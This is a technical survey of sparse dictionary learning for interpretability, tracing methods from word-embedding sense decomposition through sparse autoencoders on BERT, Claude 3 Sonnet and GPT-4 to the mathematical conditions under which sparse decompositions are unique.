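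The argument uses a simple model of how text is generated. Each short window of text has a discourse vector c, which represents its topic. The model draws c from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance Σ. It then draws the window's n words independently, choosing word w with probability proportional to exp(c · v_w), where v_w is the word's vector. Words whose vectors point the same way as c are therefore likely to appear. The model also assumes that the normalizing constant for these probabilities is a specific increasing function of the length of c.

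The rest follows by working backwards from the words to c:

- Given only the word w, the expected value of c is (Σ⁻¹ + 2I)⁻¹v_w, where I is the identity matrix.
- Given all n words in a window, it is (Σ⁻¹ + 2nI)⁻¹ times the sum of their vectors.
- Averaged over all the windows that contain w, the second value must equal the first.
- Solving for v_w gives v_w ≈ Au_w. Here u_w is the average of the word vectors in the windows around w, and the matrix A = n(Σ⁻¹ + 2I)(Σ⁻¹ + 2nI)⁻¹ is the same for every word.

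Now suppose "tie" occurs in 1,000 windows, 700 about clothing and 300 about sport. The average over all of them is 0.7 times the clothing average plus 0.3 times the sport average. Multiplying by A preserves sums, so

v_tie ≈ 0.7 · v_clothing sense + 0.3 · v_sport sense

Each sense's weight is its share of the word's occurrences, so a rare sense contributes little to the vector and is hard to recover from it.

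Arora and colleagues tested the claim with artificial ambiguous words. They picked random pairs of words, replaced every occurrence of either word in Wikipedia with a single new token, and trained a vector for that token while holding the vectors of unaffected words fixed. With ten pairs, the cosine between the trained vector and the predicted sum averaged about 0.9, although the squared error was around 30% of the predicted vector's squared length. When they merged 30,000 pairs, about 90% of the vocabulary, the cosine fell to between 0.75 and 0.77.

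For real ambiguous words, they built a vector for each sense from its definition and example sentences in the dictionary database WordNet. They then measured the cosine between each word's vector and the nearest weighted sum of its sense vectors. The average was between 0.72 and 0.76, depending on the type of word vector. This is a strong result, because a random vector in 300 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.1 with the nearest weighted sum of three others. But the test allows any weights, even negative ones, so it doesn't check whether they match the frequencies of the senses.

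### Discourse atoms

The equation for "tie" does not determine its sense vectors, because countless sets of vectors add up to v_tie. The solution is to consider all the words together. A discourse about clothing should make "shoe", "jacket" and the clothing sense of "tie" likely, so its direction can stand in for that sense. With far fewer directions than words, many words have to share each direction. Finding these directions is a sparse coding problem, which Arora and colleagues solved with K-SVD. They used 300-dimensional word vectors trained on 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia, and learned about 2,000 directions, which they called "atoms of discourse", with at most five per word.

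The table lists three of the nearest words to each of the five atoms for "tie" and "spring".

| Atoms for "tie" | Atoms for "spring" |
|---|---|
| trousers, blouse, waistcoat | beginning, until, months |
| season, teams, winning | dampers, brakes, suspension |
| scoreline, goalless, equaliser | flower, flowers, flowering |
| wires, cables, wiring | creek, brook, river |
| operatic, soprano, mezzo | humid, winters, summers |

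Most of these are recognisable senses, though two of the atoms for "tie" are about sport and opera seems to be a mistake. The last atom or two were often wrong, and allowing more than five per word would have made this worse. The atoms chosen for a word tend to point in quite different directions, so the squares of their coefficients add up to roughly the squared length of the word's vector. With many atoms, some coefficients must be too small to distinguish from noise. The coefficients were mostly positive even though the method allowed negative ones, which gives some support to Murphy and colleagues' nonnegativity constraint.

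To compare the recovered senses with human judgement, Arora and colleagues devised a "police lineup" test. College students described each of the 704 WordNet senses of 200 ambiguous words with eight related words. Their description of one sense of "bat" included "nocturnal", "wing" and "cave". The algorithm received an ambiguous word and 20 descriptions, and had to pick out those that belonged to that word rather than to others. When it picked four, 65% of its choices were right on average, and it found 75% of the true senses. With vectors from Murphy and colleagues' method in 300 dimensions, these figures were 25 and 28 points lower. Graduate students took the same test, and Arora and colleagues' algorithm did about as well as the non-native speakers among them, who had used English for seven to ten years.

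The atoms only partly explain that result. English has far more than 2,000 word senses, so the atoms are too coarse to distinguish them all. The scoring rule therefore also compared each description directly with the ambiguous word's vector.

### An autoencoder for word vectors

SPINE, short for "sparse interpretable neural embeddings", replaced iterative coding with a sparse autoencoder. Subramanian and colleagues trained it on 300-dimensional GloVe and word2vec vectors for 15,000 common words, with 1,000 atoms. They added random noise to the inputs and limited every coefficient to the range from 0 to 1. The loss has three parts:

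- the squared reconstruction error
- a penalty on any atom whose average coefficient over the vocabulary exceeds 0.15
- the sum of z(1 − z) over all the coefficients, averaged over the words

The second part alone does not make a code sparse, because an atom could satisfy it with a coefficient of 0.15 on every word. The third part is zero only when each coefficient is exactly 0 or 1, so it pushes coefficients toward those values. Subramanian and colleagues also tried an L1 penalty, but at the same reconstruction error it produced atoms that were less coherent on an automatic measure.

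The intrusion test covered 300 random atoms. Three paid online workers answered each question, and the majority answer counted. The workers found the intruder for 68% of the atoms trained on GloVe and 75% of those trained on word2vec. For the original coordinates, they found it 23% and 26% of the time, little better than guessing.

### Atoms that come with names

In all these methods, someone still has to look at an atom's top words and decide what it means. Templeton (2020), in *Word Equations*, avoided this step by using existing word vectors as the atoms. Templeton, who later co-wrote *Towards Monosemanticity*, chose 3,000 nouns, verbs and adjectives from the vocabulary of FastText, another word-embedding program. To these Templeton added 11 grammatical directions, such as the average difference between plural and singular nouns. Only the codes remained to be found, by minimising squared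 error plus an L1 penalty. The result is an equation for each word. The largest non-grammatical terms for "carbon" are

carbon ≈ 0.79 nitrogen + 0.30 fossil + 0.13 wood + 0.11 global + 0.10 atoms + …

The codes had 20 non-zero coefficients on average. Fixing the atoms instead of learning them increased the reconstruction error only slightly. Judges found the intruder 80% of the time, or 84% when they could see the atom's name.

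An atom's name can still be misleading. When Templeton trained a classifier on film reviews, the atoms with the largest weights were sensible ones like "dreadful" and "fabulous", but the atom named "shall" was also a strong predictor of a positive review. Its top words were "henceforth", "herein", "hereafter", "thereof" and "hereby". The atom apparently represented a formal, old-fashioned tone, which angry reviewers seldom use.

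### What a good intrusion score leaves open

Three of these studies gave the test to people, and all three included the method of Faruqui and colleagues.

| Study and input vectors | Original vectors | Faruqui and colleagues' method | Newer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faruqui and colleagues, four sets | 57% | 71% | – |
| Subramanian and colleagues, GloVe | 23% | 28% | 68% |
| Subramanian and colleagues, word2vec | 26% | 42% | 75% |
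| Templeton, FastText | 31% | 77% | 80% |

The older method scored from 28% to 77% in different studies, so scores can't be compared across studies. Subramanian and colleagues gave it 1,000 atoms instead of 3,000. They also tuned SPINE for coherence, but ran the older method with its recommended settings, which its inventors had tuned for word similarity. Templeton removed capitalised words and single letters from the questions, and did not require the intruder to rank high on another atom. Any of these choices could have changed the scores. In Templeton's study, the 95% confidence intervals for the scores of 77% and 80% overlap, and only the version with hints was clearly better than the older method.

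Even a high score covers only a small part of what an atom does. About 15% of SPINE's coefficients are non-zero, so an average atom is active on more than 2,000 of the 15,000 words, but the judges see only four of them. We can't infer from the coherence of the top words what the atom contributes to the rest.

The intrusion test is also a test of individual atoms, not of the codes that combine them. In Templeton's dictionary, "tornado" is mostly hurricane and typhoon, but it also includes 0.23 of "tractor" and −0.10 of "opium". Each of those atoms could get a perfect score, and the combination would still be odd. Chang and colleagues had a second test for this problem, in which people saw the start of a document and picked which of four topics did not belong to it. The closest equivalent for word vectors was Arora and colleagues' lineup.

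Coherence does not guarantee that a dictionary is useful. Subramanian and colleagues found that dictionaries with 2,000 or more atoms were more coherent than those with 1,000 but did much worse on classification tasks. In the extreme case, every word has its own atom, and the code is perfectly readable but contains no information about how words relate to each other.

Judges are harder to find for specialised vocabularies, because they have to know the words. Samadi, Akhondzadeh and colleagues (2020) had trouble finding enough medical experts for *Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Word Embeddings for Biomedical Domain*, so they instead checked whether the top words of each dimension fell into one of 93 categories from a medical thesaurus. By this measure, sparse codes were far more interpretable than the original vectors.

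### Unstable runs, empty atoms and lost accuracy

A coherent atom may also fail to reappear when the dictionary is retrained. Xia and Zhu (2023), in *Interpretable Neural Embedding with Sparse Words Self-Representation*, trained SPINE twice and found that only 7% of the top five dimensions were the same. They attributed this to the L1 penalty, which tends to choose arbitrarily among highly correlated candidates and keep only one, and to learning the dictionary from small batches, which adds variation.

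The first explanation does not fit SPINE well, since its loss has no L1 penalty. The 7% figure is hard to interpret because atoms come in an arbitrary order, and Xia and Zhu do not explain how they matched atoms between runs. As a remedy, they expressed each word as a sum of other words, which removes the need to learn a dictionary. They expected this to give repeatable results but reported no repeated runs of their own method.

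Arora and colleagues got more consistent dictionaries. They ran K-SVD several times from different random starts, and a large fraction of the atoms in one dictionary had a very close match in another, though they did not report the exact fraction. Merging two dictionaries and removing the duplicates gave one of about the same size, which is how they settled on 2,000 atoms. Their codes had at most five active atoms, compared with about 150 for SPINE, and they used a different algorithm, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Researchers have since measured agreement between runs much more carefully on language models.

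Arora and colleagues discarded about 100 of their 2,000 atoms as meaningless. These atoms were either active on a very large number of words or not close to any word. They suspected that such atoms absorb patterns of grammar and common function words that their model of text leaves out. Templeton notes that when Zhang, Chen, Cheung and Olshausen applied sparse coding to word2vec in 2019, they had to merge many redundant atoms by clustering before they could interpret the rest.

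Sparse coding also made the vectors worse at some tasks. Subramanian and colleagues reported the scores below, which are correlations with human ratings for word similarity and accuracy for the other two tasks. Noun-phrase bracketing means deciding which words in a phrase group together, as in "(blood pressure) medicine".

| Task and input vectors | Original | Faruqui and colleagues' method | SPINE |
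|---|---|---|---|
| Word similarity, GloVe | 66.8 | 66.8 | 64.8 |
| Word similarity, word2vec | 68.4 | 63.7 | 62.8 |
| Noun-phrase bracketing, GloVe | 73.1 | 70.3 | 74.9 |
| Noun-phrase bracketing, word2vec | 78.1 | 72.2 | 75.4 |
| Question type, GloVe | 82.8 | 89.2 | 88.2 |
| Question type, word2vec | 88.4 | 91.8 | 92.4 |

Question classification improved throughout, but bracketing scores with word2vec vectors fell by three to six points. Xia and Zhu repeated the bracketing test and found similar losses for word2vec. But Faruqui and colleagues had reported gains on the same task with 3,000 atoms, so the smaller dictionary may partly explain the losses.

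The largest loss was on analogies such as those involving "king" and "queen". FastText vectors solved 88% of them, while Templeton's codes with 20 active atoms solved 20%. Rebuilding ordinary vectors from those codes raised the figure only to 33%, so most of the necessary information was gone. With a weaker penalty and 127 active atoms, the codes solved 50% and the rebuilt vectors 83%, so the information had largely survived but was hard to use when comparing codes directly. Templeton points out that sparse coding can give very different codes to similar vectors. If one word's code uses a "hurricane" atom and another's uses a "typhoon" atom, the codes have no atom in common, even though the two atoms point in nearly the same direction.

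## Sparse dictionaries for language model activations

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, starts with the same vector for "left" in "she left the room" and "the left bank". Each layer then reads the token's vector and adds its own output, which brings in information from the surrounding text. This running total is called the token's residual stream. Researchers can take vectors from the residual stream after any layer, or from inside a layer, such as from its MLP neurons.

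One vector per occurrence gives far more data than one vector per word. SPINE learned from 15,000 vectors, while Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion from a model with a single layer. Atoms are also harder to interpret, because an atom's strongest examples are now positions in passages of text rather than words, and someone has to work out what the passages have in common. But researchers can test an atom in a running model, which they can't do with word vectors, by removing it from the vector, letting the model finish its computation, and seeing how its prediction changes.

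### One dictionary for all of BERT's layers

In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen, Olshausen and LeCun (2021) applied sparse coding to BERT, a Google language model with 12 layers and 768-dimensional vectors. They learned a single dictionary from the vectors of all the layers, reasoning that each layer only adds to the residual stream, so a direction that appears early should persist. They computed non-negative codes with an accelerated form of ISTA, and gave frequent words less weight so that "the" and "a" would not dominate the atoms.

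Because the layers shared a dictionary, Yun and colleagues could follow one atom from layer to layer. At layer 0, the strongest examples of atom 30 were the word "left" in several senses. By layer 2 most of them meant "departed", and by layer 4 all of them did. On a corpus with hand-marked parts of speech, a classifier given only this atom's coefficient at layer 4 separated the verb from other uses with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 96.5%. A copy of BERT trained to tag parts of speech scored 96.3%. The comparison slightly favors the atom, since its classifier only had to handle one word.

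Other atoms responded to patterns spanning several words. One responded to unit conversions such as "56 inches (140 cm)", which made up 0% of its 200 strongest examples at layer 6, 64.5% at layer 8 and 95.5% at layer 10. To test the label "consecutive adjectives" for another atom, Yun and colleagues rewrote a music review that strongly activated it. The atom's coefficient was 9.5 for the original, 9.2 with different words of praise, 8.2 with negative adjectives and 6.2 with neutral ones such as "smooth" and "electronic". It was zero for an unrelated sentence. The drop for neutral adjectives suggests that the atom responds to opinionated description as well as to grammar.

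Yun and colleagues labeled each atom after reading its strongest examples, but a label may not fit even those. They labeled one atom "male name", but its 15 published examples include a sentence about a mushroom and another about a dinosaur.

### From toy data to small language models

The next step was to replace iterative coding with a sparse autoencoder. *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022), an interim report from the AI safety company Conjecture, first tried this on artificial data built from known directions. Each vector was a sum of a few random directions from a set twice as large as the number of dimensions. Some directions were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. The autoencoder recovered the true directions over an almost tenfold range of L1 penalties. It still recovered nearly all of them when the dictionary was eight times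 larger than necessary. This surprised the researchers, who had thought it might reconstruct the vectors well without finding the true directions.

The results on a six-layer language model were much less clear. In the artificial data, dead atoms appeared when the dictionary was too large, which let the researchers estimate the right size. In the language model, none appeared even in the largest dictionary. Conjecture took this as very weak evidence that a model with 256-dimensional vectors held more than 100,000 features. Lee Sharkey, one of the researchers, later regretted publishing the number and strongly suspected that the dictionaries had not been trained for long enough.

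Huben and colleagues, supervised by Sharkey, then trained autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open models. One of their atoms was active almost only on apostrophes. Removing it from the residual stream lowered the prediction of "s" the most, the letter that follows the apostrophe in "let's" and in possessives. Two other atoms covered the apostrophes in words like "I'll" and "don't". The label "apostrophe" would therefore have been too broad for any of the three, although it fits all their strongest examples.

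### An atom for Arabic script

Bricken and colleagues examined a few atoms in much more detail. Their language model had one layer with 512 MLP neurons, and the dictionary they studied most had 4,096 atoms. One of these, A/1/3450, seemed to respond to Arabic script. This hypothesis is easy to test because the script has its own range of character codes, so a program can recognise it.

Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the atom was active, about 600 times its overall share. The 81% figure varied with the size of the coefficient, from 25% where the atom was barely active to 98% where the coefficient exceeded 5. Bricken and colleagues were unsure how to interpret the weak activations, but argued that these activations matter less because a small coefficient has a small effect on the model's output.

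Atom A/1/3450 did not fire on all Arabic text. It often missed the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the"), where a different atom was active. When the tokenizer split a character into two tokens, the atom usually fired only on the second, and another atom fired on the first. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the atom's coefficient and the program's measure of Arabic script was 0.74.

The autoencoder was trained only on MLP activations, not on the model's predictions, so Bricken and colleagues' evidence about the model's output is independent of that training. In a one-layer model, multiplying an atom's direction by the remaining weights gives an estimate of how much the atom raises or lowers the score of each possible next token. The tokens that A/1/3450 raised most were Arabic characters and parts of them. Setting its coefficient to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic text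 but better at predicting a full stop. When Bricken and colleagues gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the atom at its highest observed value, the model continued in Arabic script instead of counting.

No single neuron matched the atom. The neuron whose activity correlated best with it responded to a mixture of non-English languages, and the atom's direction had sizeable coefficients on 27 neurons. A dictionary for a second model trained from a different random initialization contained a very similar atom.

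Bricken and colleagues chose this atom because it was easy to test, so it isn't representative of the other 4,095. Their other detailed cases were less clear. The correlation between an atom and its test was 0.80 for DNA, 0.55 for Hebrew and 0.38 for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. They attributed the base64 figure mostly to the test, which also counted hexadecimal strings, even though a separate atom responded to those.

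### How atoms get their labels

Labeling an atom or neuron by reading only the passages that activate it most strongly can make it look more coherent than it is, because unrelated uses may appear only at lower levels of activity. Bricken and colleagues therefore divided the range of each atom's coefficients into 11 bands and sampled passages from all of them. One of the researchers scored the bands without knowing whether they came from atoms or neurons. The median score was 12 for atoms and 0 for neurons. Scores above 8 counted as quite interpretable, and 0 meant that the researcher could not form a hypothesis.

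Nobody can do this for millions of atoms, so most labels now come from another language model. The usual procedure, which Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2023 to explain neurons, has three steps:

1. A language model sees passages with the atom's coefficient marked on each token, and writes a short description.
2. A second copy sees the description and new passages without the coefficients, and predicts the coefficient on each token.
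3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true coefficients.

Scores varied widely among the first five atoms in one of Huben and colleagues' dictionaries. "Instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, worse than no description. In the early layers, their atoms scored well above the original coordinates, random directions and principal components on average. By layer 4 they were only about as good as directions from ICA, and in the final layer the improvement was minimal.

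Huben and colleagues offered two explanations: sparse autoencoders may work less well in later layers, or atoms there may be about the token the model will produce, which the labelling model is not shown. Bricken and colleagues tested descriptions against the output directly by giving Claude the description of an atom and asking whether the atom should make a given token more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for atoms and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

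Detection scoring, which O'Neill and colleagues used for their GPT-2 dictionaries, takes less compute because the model only has to pick the passages that activate the atom. Recall is the share of activating passages that the model picks, and precision is the share of its picks that activate the atom.

A description's score depends heavily on the passages used to test it. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes a case from the work of Bills and colleagues in which a unit fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but a description that covered every "stop" scored highly. Suppose "stop" occurs 1,000 times in a collection and follows "don't" or "can't" in 50 of them. The description "the word stop" then has 100% recall and 5% precision. If the test mixes activating passages with random text, hardly any of the random passages will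 contain "stop", so the test won't reveal the low precision. Gao and colleagues expect this problem to get worse in larger dictionaries, whose atoms are more specific.

*Scaling Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's study of Claude 3 Sonnet, has the same gap. In one test, Claude 3 Opus rated about 1,000 activations of each of four chosen atoms, from 0 if the atom's description was irrelevant to the text to 3 if it clearly identified the text. Strong activations scored highly. But this only checks whether the concept is present when the atom is active. Checking the converse, whether the atom is active whenever the concept is present, requires an unbiased collection of texts about the concept, which the researchers found difficult to produce. As a basic check, they showed that their Golden Gate Bridge atom responded to the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages.

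Gao and colleagues made both measurements practical by using much simpler descriptions: short token sequences with wildcards. One atom's description had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, while another's had 0.06 and 0.05. A low score may mean that the atom is incoherent or that its meaning can't be expressed in a few tokens, and the method cannot distinguish these cases.

### Scaling up to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

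In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI both applied sparse autoencoders to models that the public was using.

| | *Scaling Monosemanticity* | Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4 |
| Position in the residual stream | halfway through the model | five-sixths of the way through |
| Coding rule | ReLU with an L1 penalty | TopK |
| Atoms in the largest dictionary | 34 million | 16 million |
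| Dead atoms in that dictionary | 65% | 7% |

OpenAI's dictionary was half the size of Anthropic's but had more live atoms, about 15 million compared with 12 million. Anthropic also trained a dictionary with 1 million atoms, of which 2% were dead, and one with 4 million, of which 35% were dead. In all three Anthropic dictionaries, an average of fewer than 300 atoms were active per token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance.

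Some of the atoms for Claude 3 Sonnet were much more abstract than those from small models. One fired on a misspelt variable name, "rihgt", in a Python program. It also fired on similar mistakes in C and Scheme, and on division by zero, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. The researchers concluded that it represented a broad range of errors in code, though probably not all of them. The atom for the Golden Gate Bridge responded to photographs of the bridge even though the dictionary was trained only on text. Few atoms copied a neuron. In a random sample, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in the earlier layers.

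Gao and colleagues measured how the reconstruction error depends on the number of atoms n and the number active at once, k. For GPT-4, they fitted the formula

error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 log k − 0.017 log n − 0.042 log k · log n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 log k)

On this scale, always predicting the average vector gives an error of 1. With 32 active atoms, the formula gives an error of about 0.36 for a million atoms and 0.30 for 16 million. The second term does not depend on n, so adding atoms never brings the error below about 0.20. Gao and colleagues suggest that the vectors may contain unstructured noise or some other kind of structure. If they contain other structure, the first premise of the case for sparse dictionaries, that representations are sparse sums of directions up to a small error, would be only partly true.

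That floor describes the dictionaries they trained and cannot hold for arbitrarily large ones. We would learn nothing about the model from an infinitely large dictionary, but it could reconstruct every vector perfectly with one active atom, as Gao and colleagues also point out, because it would have atoms everywhere in the space.

Larger dictionaries also need more text. For GPT-4, the number of training tokens needed for the error to settle grew as the number of atoms to the power 0.65, so doubling the atoms took about 57% more tokens. Gao and colleagues expect this trend to break down, because each atom would eventually have almost no examples to train on. Larger language models also needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

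To measure how much the remaining error matters, Gao and colleagues ran GPT-4 with the reconstruction in place of the true residual stream vector. A common score compares the resulting loss of accuracy with the loss from replacing the vector with zeros. By this measure, the 16-million-atom dictionary preserved 98.2% of the model's performance. But replacing the vector with zeros does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well. Gao and colleagues preferred to estimate how much computation it would take to train a language model that predicts text as well as GPT-4 does with the reconstruction. They found that it would take 10% of the computation used to train GPT-4.

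Bricken and colleagues used the more lenient score for their one-layer model. It was 79% for the dictionary with the Arabic atom and 94.5% for one with 131,072 atoms. Their comparison is stricter than the one for GPT-4 because they removed only the MLP's contribution, but they still advised taking the numbers "with a significant grain of salt".

None of the three groups had a measure that could establish whether a dictionary was right. The abstract of *Scaling Monosemanticity* lists as a significant limitation that the researchers lacked rigorous methods for checking whether their atoms faithfully capture the model's computations. Gao and colleagues found that many randomly chosen activations, especially in GPT-4, did not fit a single meaning well. They add that their 64-token training passages may have been too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

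### Concepts without an atom

Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name streets in many of them, but Anthropic's largest dictionary had atoms for only about 60% of the boroughs. To search for each borough's atom, the researchers gave the model a phrase that named the borough, generated descriptions of the five most active atoms, and had a person judge whether any description specifically identified that borough.

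They then repeated the search for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 examples of each. Common concepts nearly always had an atom and rare ones did not. A concept's chance of having an atom passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one occurrence per N tokens, where N is the number of live atoms. For the largest dictionary, that is roughly one occurrence in 12 million tokens. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would therefore need a dictionary with about a billion live atoms.

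The reconstruction can preserve a concept even when the dictionary has no atom for it. The researchers give the example of New York City, which two atoms could specify together, one for large cities that are not capitals and one for places in New York State. Sparse codes are meant to combine atoms in this way, but it makes the dictionary less useful as an index, since anyone looking for a New York City atom would not find one.

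The Anthropic team thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of a complete set of features, if a complete set exists. They estimated that finding all the features in every layer with current methods would take much more computation than training Claude 3 Sonnet had. They called this untenable and hoped for autoencoders that needed less computation or could learn rare features from less data. They also pointed out that a model may build up one feature over several layers. Even with more computation, a dictionary for the middle layer cannot include what later layers contribute.

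### Transcoders and crosscoders

A transcoder predicts the output of a layer from its input, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs the vector it was given. For an MLP layer, the transcoder computes z = ReLU(Wx + b) from the input vector x and predicts the layer's output as Dz + c. Each atom detects one direction in the input, a row of W, and adds another to the output, a column of D. This makes it possible to trace how an atom in one layer affects atoms in later layers, which is harder through the original neurons. A skip-transcoder adds a linear map from input to output, so the atoms only have to account for the rest of the output. A cross-layer transcoder reads the input at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and the later ones.

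A crosscoder describes the vectors from several layers with a single code. For two layers, it approximates the first vector as D₁z and the second as D₂z, so each atom has one coefficient but a separate direction in each layer. A feature that persists or builds up across both layers can then have one atom instead of the two that separate autoencoders would need. Yun and colleagues had instead used the same directions in every layer and a separate code for each layer. The two vectors can also come from different models, such as a model before and after fine-tuning, to show which atoms the models share.

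### Open dictionaries

Outside researchers cannot inspect the activations of Claude or GPT-4, so they depend on dictionaries trained on the activations of open models. Gao and colleagues released a set for GPT-2 Small, and developers of newer models have since published much larger collections.

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of JumpReLU autoencoders and skip-transcoders for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page adds that the autoencoders use Matryoshka training, and its *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* also lists crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders. Each autoencoder for a base model has a second version tuned on the corresponding chat model. By contrast, Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet were not trained on any text in the chat format, which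 their creators considered a limitation.

Google DeepMind presents the collection as a way to investigate problems such as hallucinations and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) lets anyone browse the atoms for the largest chat model, and the site is adding tools for tracing how the atoms influence one another. But the team that built the collection has given lower priority to fundamental research on sparse autoencoders.

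*Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers seven models from Alibaba's Qwen family, with 1.7 to 35 billion parameters, and presents its atoms as tools for developing models. Only one of the seven is a chat model. Each model has two TopK dictionaries per layer, one with 50 active atoms and one with 100, for a total of 544 dictionaries. The dictionaries have between 32,000 and 128,000 atoms, while Anthropic's largest for Claude 3 Sonnet has about 250 times as many as the largest of these. If Anthropic's rule about frequency holds for these models, a concept that occurs less than about once in 130,000 tokens will usually have no atom of its own.

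## When a sparse decomposition is unique

Two dictionaries with different atoms could in principle reconstruct a model's activation vectors equally well, and then neither list of concepts would be a better description of the model. Interpreting models through sparse dictionaries therefore assumes that the decomposition is unique, apart from the order, sign and scale of the atoms. Mathematicians worked out exact conditions for uniqueness well before anyone trained a sparse autoencoder on a language model.

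Suppose a dictionary D with p atoms reconstructs N vectors to within an error ε, using at most k atoms for each. The decomposition is identifiable if every other decomposition within the same limits has a dictionary of the form DPΛ, with its codes reordered and rescaled to match. P is a permutation matrix, which reorders the atoms, and Λ is a diagonal matrix, which multiplies each atom by a non-zero number. No amount of data can determine the atoms' order or scale. When ε is greater than zero, the decompositions only have to match approximately after reordering and rescaling.

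A sparse decomposition may not be unique, because a vector can have several sparse codes in one dictionary and a set of vectors can fit several dictionaries. Even a unique decomposition may not be the one that generated the vectors. For example, principal component analysis gives unique directions when no two explain equal variance, but those directions are always perpendicular, so they can't match features that aren't perpendicular to each other.

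### Codes for a known dictionary

The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its atoms that are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them, with every weight nonzero, equals the zero vector. Donoho and Elad introduced the term in 2003. If an exact code for a vector uses fewer atoms than half the spark, every other exact code for that vector uses more atoms. Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad prove this in a few lines in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* (2009).

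- Dz and Dy both equal x, so D(z − y) = 0. The non-zero entries of z − y combine atoms into the zero vector, so there are at least as many of them as the spark.
- z − y cannot have more non-zero entries than z and y have together. L0(z) + L0(y) is therefore at least the spark.
- L0(z) is less than half the spark, so L0(y) is more than half.

In the three-atom dictionary e₁ = (1,0), e₂ = (0,1) and d = (1,1)/√2, any two atoms are linearly independent, but all three are dependent because e₁ + e₂ − √2·d = 0. The spark is therefore 3, and the theorem guarantees uniqueness only for codes with one atom. By the theorem, √2·d is the unique sparsest code for (1,1). The theorem does not apply to (1, 0.2), which has three different two-atom codes.

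The spark can be at most n + 1, since any n + 1 vectors in n dimensions are dependent. A dictionary of random Gaussian numbers reaches that maximum with probability 1. In 768 dimensions, every code with up to 384 atoms would then be unique, and sparse autoencoders typically use far fewer atoms per token. But one small set of linearly dependent atoms is enough to weaken the guarantee, and a dictionary learned from language may well contain such sets. If king − man + woman − queen were exactly zero, a dictionary with those four atoms would have a spark of at most 4, and the theorem would again cover only one-atom codes. Finding the spark of a given dictionary requires searching through combinations of atoms, which is at least as hard as finding the sparsest code.

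Mutual coherence, written μ, is the largest absolute cosine between any two atoms. It is much easier to compute than the spark, which is always at least 1 + 1/μ. To see why, suppose s atoms of length 1 combine to zero, and take the one with the largest coefficient. The other s − 1 have to cancel it, and each can cancel at most a fraction μ of it, so (s − 1)μ is at least 1. A code is therefore unique if it uses fewer than (1 + 1/μ)/2 atoms.

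The coherence bound is convenient but very conservative. A dictionary of 4,096 random atoms in 768 dimensions has over eight million pairs, and the closest pair typically has a cosine of about 0.19. At that coherence, the bound guarantees uniqueness only for codes of up to three atoms, while the spark guarantees it for up to 384. Even the best possible arrangement of that many atoms has a coherence of at least 0.033, which would raise the coherence bound's limit to 15.

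Both results concern exact codes. For codes with some error, the usual condition is the restricted isometry property, which Candès, Romberg and Tao used in 2005 to prove that sparse codes can be recovered from noisy measurements. A dictionary has this property at level δ, for codes of up to k atoms, if

(1 − δ) · (length of z)² ≤ (length of Dz)² ≤ (1 + δ) · (length of z)²

for every such code z. In other words, every small set of atoms is nearly perpendicular. To compare two codes of k atoms each, one needs the property for 2k atoms, because their difference can have that many non-zero entries. If both codes reconstruct x to within ε, their reconstructions are at most 2ε apart, so the codes themselves differ by at most 2ε/√(1 − δ).

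For one-atom codes in the three-atom dictionary, δ is 0.71 and the bound is 3.7ε, so two such codes that both fit a vector closely must be nearly the same. Comparing two-atom codes can involve all three atoms, so δ is 1 and there is no bound. Checking a large dictionary directly is infeasible because there are about 3 × 10⁹⁶ ways to choose 40 atoms from 4,096.

### Dictionaries learned from data

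When the dictionary is also unknown, uniqueness depends on the data as well. *On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries* (Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein, 2006) gave early sufficient conditions. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) removed the first paper's restrictions on the competing dictionary, and *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) extended the result to noisy data. *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (Spielman, Wang and Wright, 2012) took a different approach that needs far less data but does not allow more atoms than dimensions.

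In the table, C(p, k) is the number of ways to choose k atoms from p.

| Theorem | Dictionary | Codes | Noise | Vectors that suffice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aharon and colleagues | spark above 2k, for the competitor too | every set of k atoms occurs | none | (k + 1) · C(p, k) |
| Spielman and colleagues | p = n, atoms independent | each atom active at random, independently of the rest | none | of order n log n |
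| Hillar and Sommer | spark above 2k | every set of k atoms occurs | none | k · C(p, k)² |
| Garfinkle and Hillar | spark above 2k, or a weaker condition | for each atom, the sets containing it share no other atom | bounded | p(k − 1) · C(p, k) + p |

All four also need variety in the coefficients, so that vectors with the same support do not line up by coincidence.

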